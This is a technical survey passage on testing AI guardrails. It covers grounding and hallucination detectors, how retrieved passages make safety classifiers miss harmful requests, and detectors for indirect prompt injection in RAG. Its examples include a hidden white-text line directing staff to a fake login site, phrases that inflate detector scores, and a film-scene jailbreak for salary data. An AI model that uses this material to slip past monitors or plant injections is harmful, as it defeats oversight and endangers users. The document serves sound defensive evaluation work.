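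Adding the camera image raised the bypass rate for both guardrails that could read images, whether they checked the instruction or the plan. The same happened when DeepSeek-V3.2 controlled the robot. This was the most surprising result, because an image should help a guardrail notice hazards such as a candle next to a curtain. Wang and colleagues conclude that naive fusion, which gives the detector all its inputs together, may dilute the safety signal. Most of the picture shows ordinary household objects, which could push the detector towards a verdict of "safe". They suggest giving more weight to the text or checking the text and image against each other.

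But the image also reduced false alarms, so part of the effect may be that the detectors flagged less of everything, as they would with a higher threshold. That can't fully explain EMBGuard's results. The text version caught 62.0% of attacks and blocked 31.1% of safe instructions. Randomly discarding enough of its alarms to lower the second figure to 19.4%, the rate with the image, would still have left it catching about 39% of attacks, compared with 33.8% for the version with the image. Llama Guard does slightly better with the image than it would with alarms discarded at random, so its results don't show whether the image made it worse at telling attacks from safe instructions. An evaluator could test this by setting both versions to the same false positive rate and comparing how many attacks each one catches.

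## Testing grounding and hallucination detectors

An evaluator testing a jailbreak detector usually knows in advance whether each prompt is meant as a jailbreak. Grounding takes more work to label, because someone has to read every answer against the source documents. Depending on the benchmark, that person labels the whole answer, a sentence or a few words.

### From an answer to a verdict

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a family of small grounding detectors and a benchmark for testing them, LLM-AggreFact. The detectors treat each sentence of an answer as one claim and score it against each document separately, with scores usually between 0 and 1. The highest of these is the claim's final score, and the claim counts as supported if that score is above 0.5.

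Suppose an employee asks how much leave she could have next year, and the search fetches two passages from the staff handbook:

- Passage A: "Full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave a year."
- Passage B: "Staff may carry over up to five unused days into the next year, with their manager's approval."

The assistant replies in three sentences. The scores here are invented:

| Sentence in the answer | Score with A | Score with B | Detector's verdict | Correct label |
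|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 25 days of leave. | 0.97 | 0.04 | Supported | Supported |
| They can carry over five unused days without asking anyone. | 0.02 | 0.21 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| So a full-time employee could have 30 days next year. | 0.12 | 0.30 | Unsupported | Supported |

The detector gets the last sentence wrong because neither passage contains both numbers. Tang and colleagues assume that one document is enough to support each claim. When it isn't, they suggest giving the detector several documents at once, though their own datasets did not require this.

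The score for a whole answer depends on how the evaluator combines the judgments on its claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) uses a strict rule that counts an answer as grounded only if every claim in it is grounded. The answer about leave correctly fails under this rule, even though one of the detector's two alarms is false.

LLM-AggreFact measures detectors by balanced accuracy:

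balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

In the example, the detector passes one of two supported claims and flags the only unsupported one, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.5 + 1), or 0.75. In the terms used for jailbreak detectors, balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 − false positive rate + recall).

The sentence about carrying over leave contains two facts. Passage B supports the five days but contradicts "without asking anyone". Many fact-checking systems would split the sentence and check each fact separately. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this. Splitting raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points, lowered their best model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "they" with "full-time staff", did not help either.

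### Teaching a small model to combine sentences

The third sentence of the example is hard because the evidence is in two places. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write training examples with the same difficulty. For a fact such as "the office closes at 3 pm on Christmas Eve", GPT-4 would write two sentences that support it only together, such as "the office normally closes at 5 pm" and "the office closes two hours early on Christmas Eve". It then wrote one document containing both sentences and others with one of them missing. A detector trained on these documents can't succeed just by matching the phrase "Christmas Eve".

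Three of the researchers checked 80 of the synthetic examples by hand and found about four in five labels correct. The data still improved their best model, whose average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9% without it. That model has 770 million parameters and checked the benchmark's 13,000 test claims for $0.24, while GPT-4 cost $107 and scored 0.6 points higher. The lower cost matters because a long answer can contain dozens of facts to check.

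### Labels for answers, sentences and words

Four benchmarks often appear in papers on grounding:

| Benchmark | Texts | What annotators label |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | Summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases | The whole text |
| LLM-AggreFact | Summaries, answers to questions and sentences from Wikipedia | Each claim, usually a sentence |
| RAGTruth | Answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions written from business data | The words that the source does not support |
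| FaithBench | Summaries by ten language models | The unsupported words, with a grade for each |

The unit of labelling matters when a detector is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a detector flags only the first sentence of the answer about leave, which is correct, and misses the claim that nobody has to ask. With one label for the whole answer, as in TRUE, the detector is scored as correct because the answer is ungrounded. With a label for each sentence, it makes two errors. With labels for words, an evaluator could also check whether a detector flags "without asking anyone" but not the five days. One label per answer is enough for an operator who only wants to regenerate bad answers, but an operator who wants to delete the unsupported part needs labels for words.

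LLM-AggreFact now includes RAGTruth, with its answers split into sentences. In LLM-AggreFact's set of summaries of CNN news articles, however, each claim is a whole summary, averaging 3.2 sentences, because the original annotators did not label individual sentences.

FaithBench is harder by design, since it consists of summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. The best detector in its original test had a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Unlike labels that are only "supported" or "unsupported", FaithBench's grades also separate unwanted additions from benign ones, such as a true piece of general knowledge that the source doesn't mention.

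### Scores from 2024 to November 2026

The table compares results on LLM-AggreFact, in per cent. The 2024 scores come from *MiniCheck* and are now outdated. The 2025 score comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small detectors that reason before they answer. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the 2026 scores, including those on the public leaderboard as of 15 November. RAGTruth was added to the benchmark later, so the column for the ten original datasets allows scores to be compared across years.

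| System | Year | Ten original datasets | RAGTruth | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 2024 | 74.7 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Clef | 2026 | 78.2 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 79.5 |

Clef and nimble-v4-max are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines two such models with a general-purpose one, and it counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, finalized the system before the test, ran the test once and published their predictions, so others can check the score. But they keep the prompts, rules and model names secret, so nobody else can rerun the system.

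Gains since 2024 are modest, about three points over GPT-4 on the same ten datasets. Scores have barely changed on ExpertQA, whose questions were written by specialists. GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six systems with the highest published averages now score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The labels may be part of the problem, since such different detectors all reach about the same score.

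The differences at the top of the table are too small to mean much. The average gives each dataset equal weight, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and the CNN set has 558, of which 57 are unsupported. GauntletScore detected 33 of those 57, while the better of its two decision models detected 21 when used alone. Those 12 extra detections add nearly a point to GauntletScore's average over 29,320 claims, and the five best published systems are only one point apart.

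Hobbs and Hinson say that many of GauntletScore's gains on the CNN set came from reading a long summary one sentence at a time. GauntletScore was too strict on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, where it passed 71% of the supported claims and the same decision model alone passed 88%. In a sample of its errors, some were caused by fair paraphrases and trivial missing details. Splitting may therefore be worthwhile for long claims but harmful for short ones. The evidence from 2024 is mixed even for long claims, since splitting the CNN summaries into facts raised GPT-4's score by 3.4 points but lowered the score of Tang and colleagues' best model by 4.0.

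### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but the number of false alarms does. In RAGTruth, annotators found 7.8% of the claims unsupported. Precision follows from Hobbs and Hinson's error rates:

| | GauntletScore | One of its decision models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 90.8% | 78.9% |
| Supported claims flagged | 15.1% | 7.3% |
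| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Precision | 34% | 48% |

GauntletScore has higher balanced accuracy than the single model, but two-thirds of its alarms are false. The problem is worse when one flagged sentence is enough to reject an answer. If false alarms on different sentences were independent, GauntletScore would reject 56% of fully grounded five-sentence answers, and the single model would reject 32%. A company that regenerates every rejected answer might therefore prefer the single model.

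Detectors can also underestimate error rates. Godbole and Jia used detectors to estimate how often language models make unsupported claims in summaries of interviews. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for single claims and up to 29.8 points for whole summaries, because missing one unsupported claim can make a whole summary appear fully supported.

Detectors with similar scores may also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared two models that are now old, GPT-4 Turbo and a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, whose average scores were 76.2% and 77.4%. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On ExpertQA, they had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while the MiniCheck model's figures were nearly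 the reverse. The two OpenAI models in NVIDIA's fact-checking test differed in a similar way.

### Detecting hallucinations without documents

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* excludes the "closed book" case, where there are no passages to compare an answer with, from the benchmark's focus. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests language models rather than detectors, has separate tests for answers with and without passages. It recommends analysing the results separately for the fullest picture, but also averages them with results from its tests of search and of questions about images to give one headline score.

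The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists contradictions among repeated answers as a possible sign of hallucination, and the hallucination rail in NeMo Guardrails relies on them. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. The software collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the assistant has no passage about parental leave and answers the question ten times. It says 16 weeks four times, 12 weeks three times and 18 weeks three times. The shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so H is 1.09. If all ten answers give 16 weeks, H is 0, even if no two use the same words. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would count as ten different answers and give the highest possible value, 2.30.

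Like the NeMo rail, semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time. If the company offers no such leave but the model always outputs "16 weeks", H is 0, as it would be for a correct answer, because the calculation compares the model's answers only with each other. This can easily happen when a mistake is common in the model's training text, or when the company's rule differs from the usual one.

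The limit on recall can be severe. Suppose that 60 of 100 false answers vary between tries and the model repeats the other 40 every time. No threshold can catch more than 60 of the false answers without also flagging every correct answer that the model repeats consistently. A question such as "What is one benefit of working here?" can also cause false alarms because it has many correct answers.

Probes don't require generating extra answers. A probe, like those Fomin trained to detect attacks, is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals, or activations. Since it learns from labelled examples, it doesn't depend on whether answers agree. It may detect a confident error if the activations differ from those for a true answer, but a model that has learned something false may process it much like a fact.

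Probes usually read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so they don't work with closed models, and each new model needs a new probe. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid these limits by using a separate language model as an observer. The observer processes the documents, question and answer in a single pass, without generating text. The probe averages the activations from one of the observer's middle layers over the words of the answer, then applies logistic regression.

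Rathmayr and colleagues compared the probe with asking the observer model whether the documents support the answer. For each of four observer models, asking gave an AUC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. A language model's activations can therefore contain information about grounding that its stated verdict does not reflect. The team also limited the probe's capacity to memorise, which helped reduce the gap between its training and test AUC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01. The small gap is a good sign, but it doesn't show how well the probe would work on a different kind of document.

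This probe reads documents, so it is a grounding detector. If the handbook gave the correct length of parental leave, the probe could in principle flag the repeated "16 weeks". Without a relevant passage, it could at best report that the answer lacks support.

### Phrases that raise the score

Most tests of grounding detectors have no opponent, but a few stress tests show that some detectors are easy to fool.

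Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were especially common in high-scoring summaries and used them to make the sentence fragment "the document discusses". Adding it to a summary raised the scores of several specialised detectors, including MiniCheck, by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one example, which they chose as a striking case, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold.

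The phrase hardly affected GPT-4o mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to act as a detector. They also tested it on Wikipedia articles and on versions altered to contain a false fact. With the original articles, it scored an unsupported statement higher than a supported one 0.2% of the time. With the altered articles, where the unsupported statement was the true one, this rose to about 3%. The rate is still low, but the increase matters for a company whose rules differ from common practice, because a general model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the company's handbook.

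Detectors can also miss errors in copied text. Godbole and Jia measured how many pairs of neighbouring words in a claim also appear in its document. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. An answer that copied passage B but changed "five unused days" to "fifteen unused days" would be such a claim. The detectors also wrongly rejected many supported claims with little overlap, so an assistant that explains a rule in its own words may set off more false alarms than one that copies.

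### Harmless rewording

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six detectors on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep its facts, such as using synonyms, shortening it or turning a statement into an equivalent negative one. A good detector should give the original and rewritten summaries the same score, but none of the six always did. AlignScore, a specialised detector, gave much lower scores to several kinds of rewritten legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores changed little except on rewrites that used negation, especially those of legal summaries.

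MiniCheck may look more stable here than it is, because scores that are already close to zero can't fall much further. For each sentence in a summary, Mujahid and colleagues took the most similar sentences in the source, with up to two neighbours on each side, and had the detector score the sentence against those. Even with the most neighbours, MiniCheck's average score was only 0.19 for the stories and 0.15 for the papers, compared with 0.60 for the judgments. The low averages are also worrying because experts wrote the summaries of the stories. Either the search often missed the relevant sentences or MiniCheck rejected much that was correct. The researchers had no human labels for these summaries, so they couldn't tell which.

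The lack of labels also means that nobody checked by hand whether GPT-4o's rewrites kept every fact, although an automatic check compared them with the originals. Some of the scores that fell after a rewrite may therefore have been correct.

### Attacks on the model, not the detector

Recent adversarial work on hallucination has mostly targeted the language model that writes the answers. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) rewords questions without changing their meaning until a model gives an answer that conflicts with its source. The methods it tests include PAIR, an attack program first built for jailbreaks. The rewording worked even on closed models whose internal signals the attackers could not see. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) edits prompts in response to an automated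 judge's verdicts. The judge is itself a hallucination detector, so some edits might succeed by misleading the judge instead of the model.

None of these studies lets an attacker adjust an answer step by step to make a grounding detector less likely to flag it, as Thapliyal's attack program did with a jailbreak detector. Ramprasad and Wallace came closest, but they used fixed phrases. Little is therefore known about how well grounding detectors would resist an adaptive attack.

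This gap matters even if no employee ever wants an ungrounded answer. A developer who keeps changing an assistant to improve its grounding scores is also searching for answers that score well, and may end up with empty phrases or very short replies. For example, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways to repair 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting the suspect claims reduced measured hallucination the most, while rewriting them kept the most content. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, partly because only about 40% of what the checking model flagged matched the annotators' labels. The paper points out that a repair system can improve its hallucination score indefinitely by deleting more text. A developer who measures only unsupported claims would not notice the loss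 of useful content, such as information about employees' leave.

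## What happens when a safety classifier also reads the retrieved documents

A groundedness detector has to read the retrieved passages because it compares the answer with them. If a company gives one detector the same input for every check, the check for harmful requests reads the passages too. For example, the safety check would receive a request for a film scene about the salary list along with several passages about leave.

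In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues found that harmless passages often change a guardrail's safety verdicts, usually for the worse.

### The same request with and without five passages

She et al. collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public datasets and used each one to search about 28 million passages from English Wikipedia. They placed the five best matches before the request in an ordinary RAG prompt. They then ran each guardrail on the request alone and on the version with passages. Encyclopaedia text doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, so a guardrail should classify both versions the same way.

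The test of output checks used 54,179 answers that eight language models wrote with the help of the retrieved passages. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with only the request and once with the passages as well. The answer stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the passages.

Three of the five guardrails were versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that received the same safety instructions.

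The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes, or flips, between the two versions. A negative flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and a positive flip does the reverse. Calculating the flip rate requires no labels, which helped because nobody had labelled the 54,179 answers. To find out which output flips were negative, She et al. labelled 150 of them by hand, 30 per guardrail.

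| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Negative share of flips | 72% | 64% of the 150 labelled flips |
| Highest flip rate | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-oss-20B |

### How much recall the passages cost

Suppose a guardrail flags 80 of 100 harmful requests when given only the requests. With retrieved passages added, it misses 8 of those 80 but flags 3 of the other 20. The flip rate is 11%, and 8 of those 11 flips (73%) are negative. Both percentages are close to the averages for input checks. Recall falls from 80% to 75%.

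If the flips in this example were random, about 80% would be negative, because 80% of the original verdicts were right. A high share of negative flips therefore doesn't by itself show that the passages push the guardrail in a particular direction. The change in recall is a better measure of the damage. For input checks, She and colleagues report that recall fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

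Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that drop. It flipped on 24% of the requests, and about 90% of its flips were negative, so its recall fell by about 19 points. The other four guardrails lost about 4 points on average, so the effect of a shared input depends heavily on the guardrail.

A guardrail's flip rate also depends on whether it is judging inputs or outputs. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on inputs but the highest on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on inputs and the most stable on outputs.

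The hand-labelled output flips also varied. Only a third of Llama Guard 3's 30 flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong, so the passages corrected more of its verdicts than they spoiled, although the sample is small. Some negative flips were new false alarms rather than missed harms. In a larger hand-labelled set of 200 flips, which included answers to harmless questions, 127 were negative but only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least 20 of the negative flips must have gone from "safe" to "unsafe".

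### One passage is enough

Most of the flips appeared with a single passage. As She and colleagues increased the number of passages from one to ten, the flip rate rose only slightly for most guardrails. On outputs, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' rates changed by 1.5 percentage points or less.

However, for some guardrails, a larger share of input flips went from correct to incorrect with more passages. This negative share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten for Llama Guard 4, and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. With ten passages, almost every Llama Guard 4 flip was a harmful request that it had caught before and now missed. The flip rate alone would therefore understate the effect of adding passages.

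Irrelevant passages also caused flips. When She et al. replaced the search results with random passages, the input flip rate fell for three guardrails but rose for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. The output flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. Relevant passages therefore tend to cause more flips, but the difference is modest.

The search method also affected flip rates somewhat. The main experiment used BM25, which matches words. With Contriever, which matches texts by meaning, flip rates fell for all five guardrails on inputs and for four of the five on outputs, but many flips remained.

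A likely cause is dilution, where harmful text becomes a smaller share of what the guardrail reads. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrails. Average recall fell from 76% for 256-word inputs to 25% for 32,768-word inputs. When they instead padded the inputs with copies of the harmful text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so length alone explains less than half of the loss.

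Dilution could also explain why one passage is enough. Each Wikipedia passage has at least 1,000 characters, or very roughly 160 words. A 15-word request makes up less than a tenth of the input with one passage added, and about 2% with five. Llama Guard 4's recall also fell in this experiment, from 56% at 256 words to 25% at 1,024 words.

### Fewer false alarms on harmless questions

She et al. repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that look harmful, taken from XSTest and OR-Bench. Adding passages flipped the input verdict in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of these flips were from safe to unsafe, so the passages reduced false alarms overall. If every guardrail matched these averages, the false positive rate would fall by about 5 percentage points.

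Most flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", including about 72% of those on harmful requests and 67% of those on harmless questions. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate informative text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

Passages may therefore act partly like a higher threshold, as the camera image may have done for the household robot's guardrails. If so, an operator could recover some recall by lowering the threshold when the input contains passages. The study compares verdicts, not scores, so its results don't show how much this would help. Output checks did not benefit in the same way. Of 50 hand-labelled flips on answers to harmless questions, 62% were negative.

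### More reasoning and a clearer prompt

She and her colleagues tried two simple remedies. They first let the GPT-oss models reason for longer. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they report results only for GPT-oss-120B. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. A smaller share of its input flips was negative, but its recall with passages was still lower than without them.

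They then rewrote the guardrail prompt to warn that the user's message might contain retrieved passages and to tell the guardrail to ignore them. This reduced the flip rate for three of the five guardrails on inputs and for all five on outputs. But on inputs, the share of negative flips rose for four of the five. Telling a guardrail to ignore retrieved passages is evidently less reliable than leaving them out of its input.

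These results don't rule out a good joint monitor. None of the five guardrails was trained jointly on safety and grounding, and the RAG prompt put the passages and the request together in the user's message. A joint monitor could be trained on examples that contain passages, and its template could label each text with its role, as Granite Guardian's does. The study measures what happens when a company adds documents to the input of an existing safety classifier.

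Most of the tests also used harmful requests, which are rare in an office, and people had chosen the harmless questions because they look dangerous. The results therefore don't predict how many ordinary questions about leave would get a different verdict. All the passages came from Wikipedia, but *LongGuard* found similar losses of recall when the added text was conversation, program code or Chinese.

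### Attacks that only the documents reveal

If no safety check read the retrieved documents, the company would be open to indirect prompt injection. A detector that reads only the employee's question cannot catch the line of white text on the leave page that sends staff to a fake login site.

A check on the answer might notice the link to the fake site, but by then the model has already followed the hidden instruction. An assistant with access to email could have forwarded private files before writing any answer. Stopping the attack beforehand requires a detector that reads the documents.

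Ordinary safety classifiers are poorly suited to detecting attacks in retrieved documents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, planted instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda in passages from two question-answering datasets. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 39% of them in any test. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested detectors on product descriptions that attackers had altered to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. With equal numbers of altered and clean descriptions, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 26% or less on six of the seven attacks. Safety classifiers probably miss these attacks because they look for harmful topics, and a line such as "recommend this toaster" isn't about one.

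Specialised detectors can do much better, but their results vary widely between tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 of them on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel and banking. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In both, the detector reads the text that software tools return to the assistant. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

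For AgentDojo and τ-bench, the paper replays the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, once in a clean environment and once with planted attacks. An output counts as injected if it differs from the clean version. The table gives some of the detectors' recall at a 1% false positive rate. The last column gives the false positive rate on clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold.

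| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | Default FPR, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

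PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its public training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks in this test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing instructions it had seen and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so having seen the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. That detector leads both agent benchmarks, and its training data has no known overlap with them.

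False alarms can make a detector unusable. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. A deployment that stopped every task in which PIGuard flagged something would stop about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks that contain no attack.

A staff handbook probably resembles BIPIA's emails more than the structured records in the two agent benchmarks. On BIPIA, no detector except PIGuard caught more than 57.2% of the attacks. Detectors could catch an even smaller share of real attacks, because the test attacks all come from fixed lists and don't adapt to the detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also found that results depend on the test. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 69.3% of hijacking instructions embedded in documents, and it gave those wrong verdicts with high confidence, so lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of them.

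### Scanning the documents separately

The company doesn't have to choose between showing the documents to every check and showing them to none. It could run three checks with different inputs:

- The jailbreak detector reads only the employee's question.
- An injection detector reads each retrieved passage by itself, before the passage enters the assistant's prompt.
- The groundedness detector reads the passages and the finished answer.

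The passages then cannot dilute a harmful request, and the company still checks for the white line on the leave page. One model could do all three jobs in separate calls, since the problem comes from sharing an input.

*LongGuard* offers some evidence that smaller inputs help. Chen, Wu and Hu split long texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guardrail on each chunk and flagged the whole text if the guardrail flagged any chunk. They used separate examples to choose the chunk size for each guardrail and text length. Average F1 across six guardrails rose from 65% to 82%, although the guardrails that already performed well on long texts gained little. These tests covered harmful content, so they don't prove that chunking works equally well for finding hidden instructions.

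In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers gave a classifier the system prompt, the conversation and a retrieved email together. They say that the system prompt and conversation are not particularly relevant to finding an injection, and that classifying the email alone might improve results.

A separate scan can be worthwhile even if the assistant's own model does the scanning. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models on web pages with planted instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Software acting on that verdict could have removed the page before the model used it. But strong detectors still flagged some harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rates of the frontier models, at about 4% to 5%.

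Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when the detector checks several passages per question. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean passages and its errors are independent, about 5% of questions with five clean passages will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵). Dropping a flagged passage is less disruptive than blocking the question, but it might remove the passage that contains the answer.

Removing only the suspicious sentences could limit that loss. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model to detect injections, then ran it on each sentence of an attacked document and deleted what it flagged. This removed 95% to 99% of the planted instructions, depending on the attack and its position, and rarely deleted information needed to answer the question.

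But their detectors gave more false alarms on unfamiliar documents. One trained on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, flagged none of the clean SQuAD documents but 12.4% of the clean documents from TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset. A second detector trained on the same passages also flagged none of the clean SQuAD documents, but it flagged 27.3% of those from TriviaQA. The company would need to test its detector on clean pages from its own handbook, especially pages that give staff instructions, such as how to request leave.

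### When the question changes what a document means

Some sentences are hard to judge without context. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example "Delete all previous output", which is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. Rai therefore trained a small detector to read the user's question and the retrieved text together.

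Rai tested the detector by putting the same sentence into a harmless context and a malicious one. It classified both versions correctly for 75% of 120 such pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's detector and 27% for Llama Guard 3, which read only the retrieved text. But the text around the sentence changes too, so a detector can get both versions right without seeing the question. The comparison also favours Rai's detector because its training and test examples came from the same language model. Another experiment, in which including the question reduced false alarms, provides better evidence.

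*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that adding the user's request to Sheltron's input raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, its false positive rate on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it. As with harmless passages in a safety check, text that should help a detector can make it worse if it wasn't trained on that kind of input.

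Separate scanning can also miss attacks that contain no instructions. Rai's detector caught almost none of the attacks in PoisonedRAG, a benchmark in which attackers plant fluent passages containing false facts. If someone edited the handbook to say that unused leave expires in March, an injection detector would find no command to flag, and the groundedness detector would pass the false date too. *CleanBase* (2026) looks for malicious documents in the knowledge database itself. A company could similarly check each handbook page whenever someone edits it, without delaying answers to employees' questions. However, catching the false date would still require someone who knows the real rule.

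## When a jailbroken answer is itself a hallucination

Suppose the employee's film scene works, and the payroll clerk in it says that the employee's manager earns £71,000. The assistant made that figure up, and the manager actually earns £58,000. A test that grades answers for harm but not correctness, like the one in *SoK*, could count this as a successful attack, although the employee still doesn't know what her manager earns.

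*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many reported jailbreaks are hallucinations. Its benchmark, BABYBLUE, takes the answers an earlier grader counted as successful attacks and removes those an attacker couldn't use.

### Four kinds of useless answer

Mei and colleagues describe four types of hallucination in jailbroken answers. The examples here apply them to the film scene:

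| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-conflicting | The answer opposes the request | The clerk gives a speech on why salaries are private |
| Context-conflicting | The answer starts well, then drifts to something else | The clerk opens the salary list and describes the weather |
| Fact-conflicting | The answer gives wrong information | The clerk reads out £71,000 |
| Logical incoherence | The answer contradicts or repeats itself | The clerk says "the salary is the salary" ten times |

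This is a broad use of the word "hallucination". A clerk who defends privacy says nothing false, and the assistant has followed its rule, so the grader was wrong to count this as a success. Of the four examples, only the invented salary clearly fits the definition of a false or baseless statement.

BABYBLUE has three stages. In the classification stage, a classifier from *HarmBench* (2024) checks whether the answer does what the attacker asked. If the result is yes, a language model without safety training reasons through the answer and must reach the same result.

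The textual stage checks for incoherent and irrelevant answers. Its coherence score reflects how predictable the words are, how much neighbouring sentences repeat each other, and whether the same people and things carry over from one sentence to the next. If the attacker supplied background material, another check measures how many of the names and things from that material reappear in the answer.

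The functional stage depends on the request. BABYBLUE runs computer code in an isolated environment, compares scientific claims with reference answers written by human experts, and scores harassment for toxicity. Requests that fit none of its categories get only the coherence check.

### How far attack success fell

Mei and colleagues tested BABYBLUE on 100 requests that are hard to grade, 65 of them new and 35 adapted from *HarmBench*. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over seven attacks. The first column of results counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success.

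| Model | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier | BABYBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 26% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 54% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 52% | 28% |

BABYBLUE therefore removed about half or more of the successes the HarmBench classifier had counted. On the original HarmBench requests, it removed about a quarter, lowering the average ASR from about 37% to 28% for Vicuna 13B and from 27% to 21% for an early version of GPT-4. All these models are now old.

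The order of the attacks changed too. Against Vicuna 7B, the PEZ attack had the highest ASR of the seven by the HarmBench classifier (65%) but the fifth highest by BABYBLUE (23%). A developer who used the HarmBench ranking to decide which attack to defend against first would choose the wrong one.

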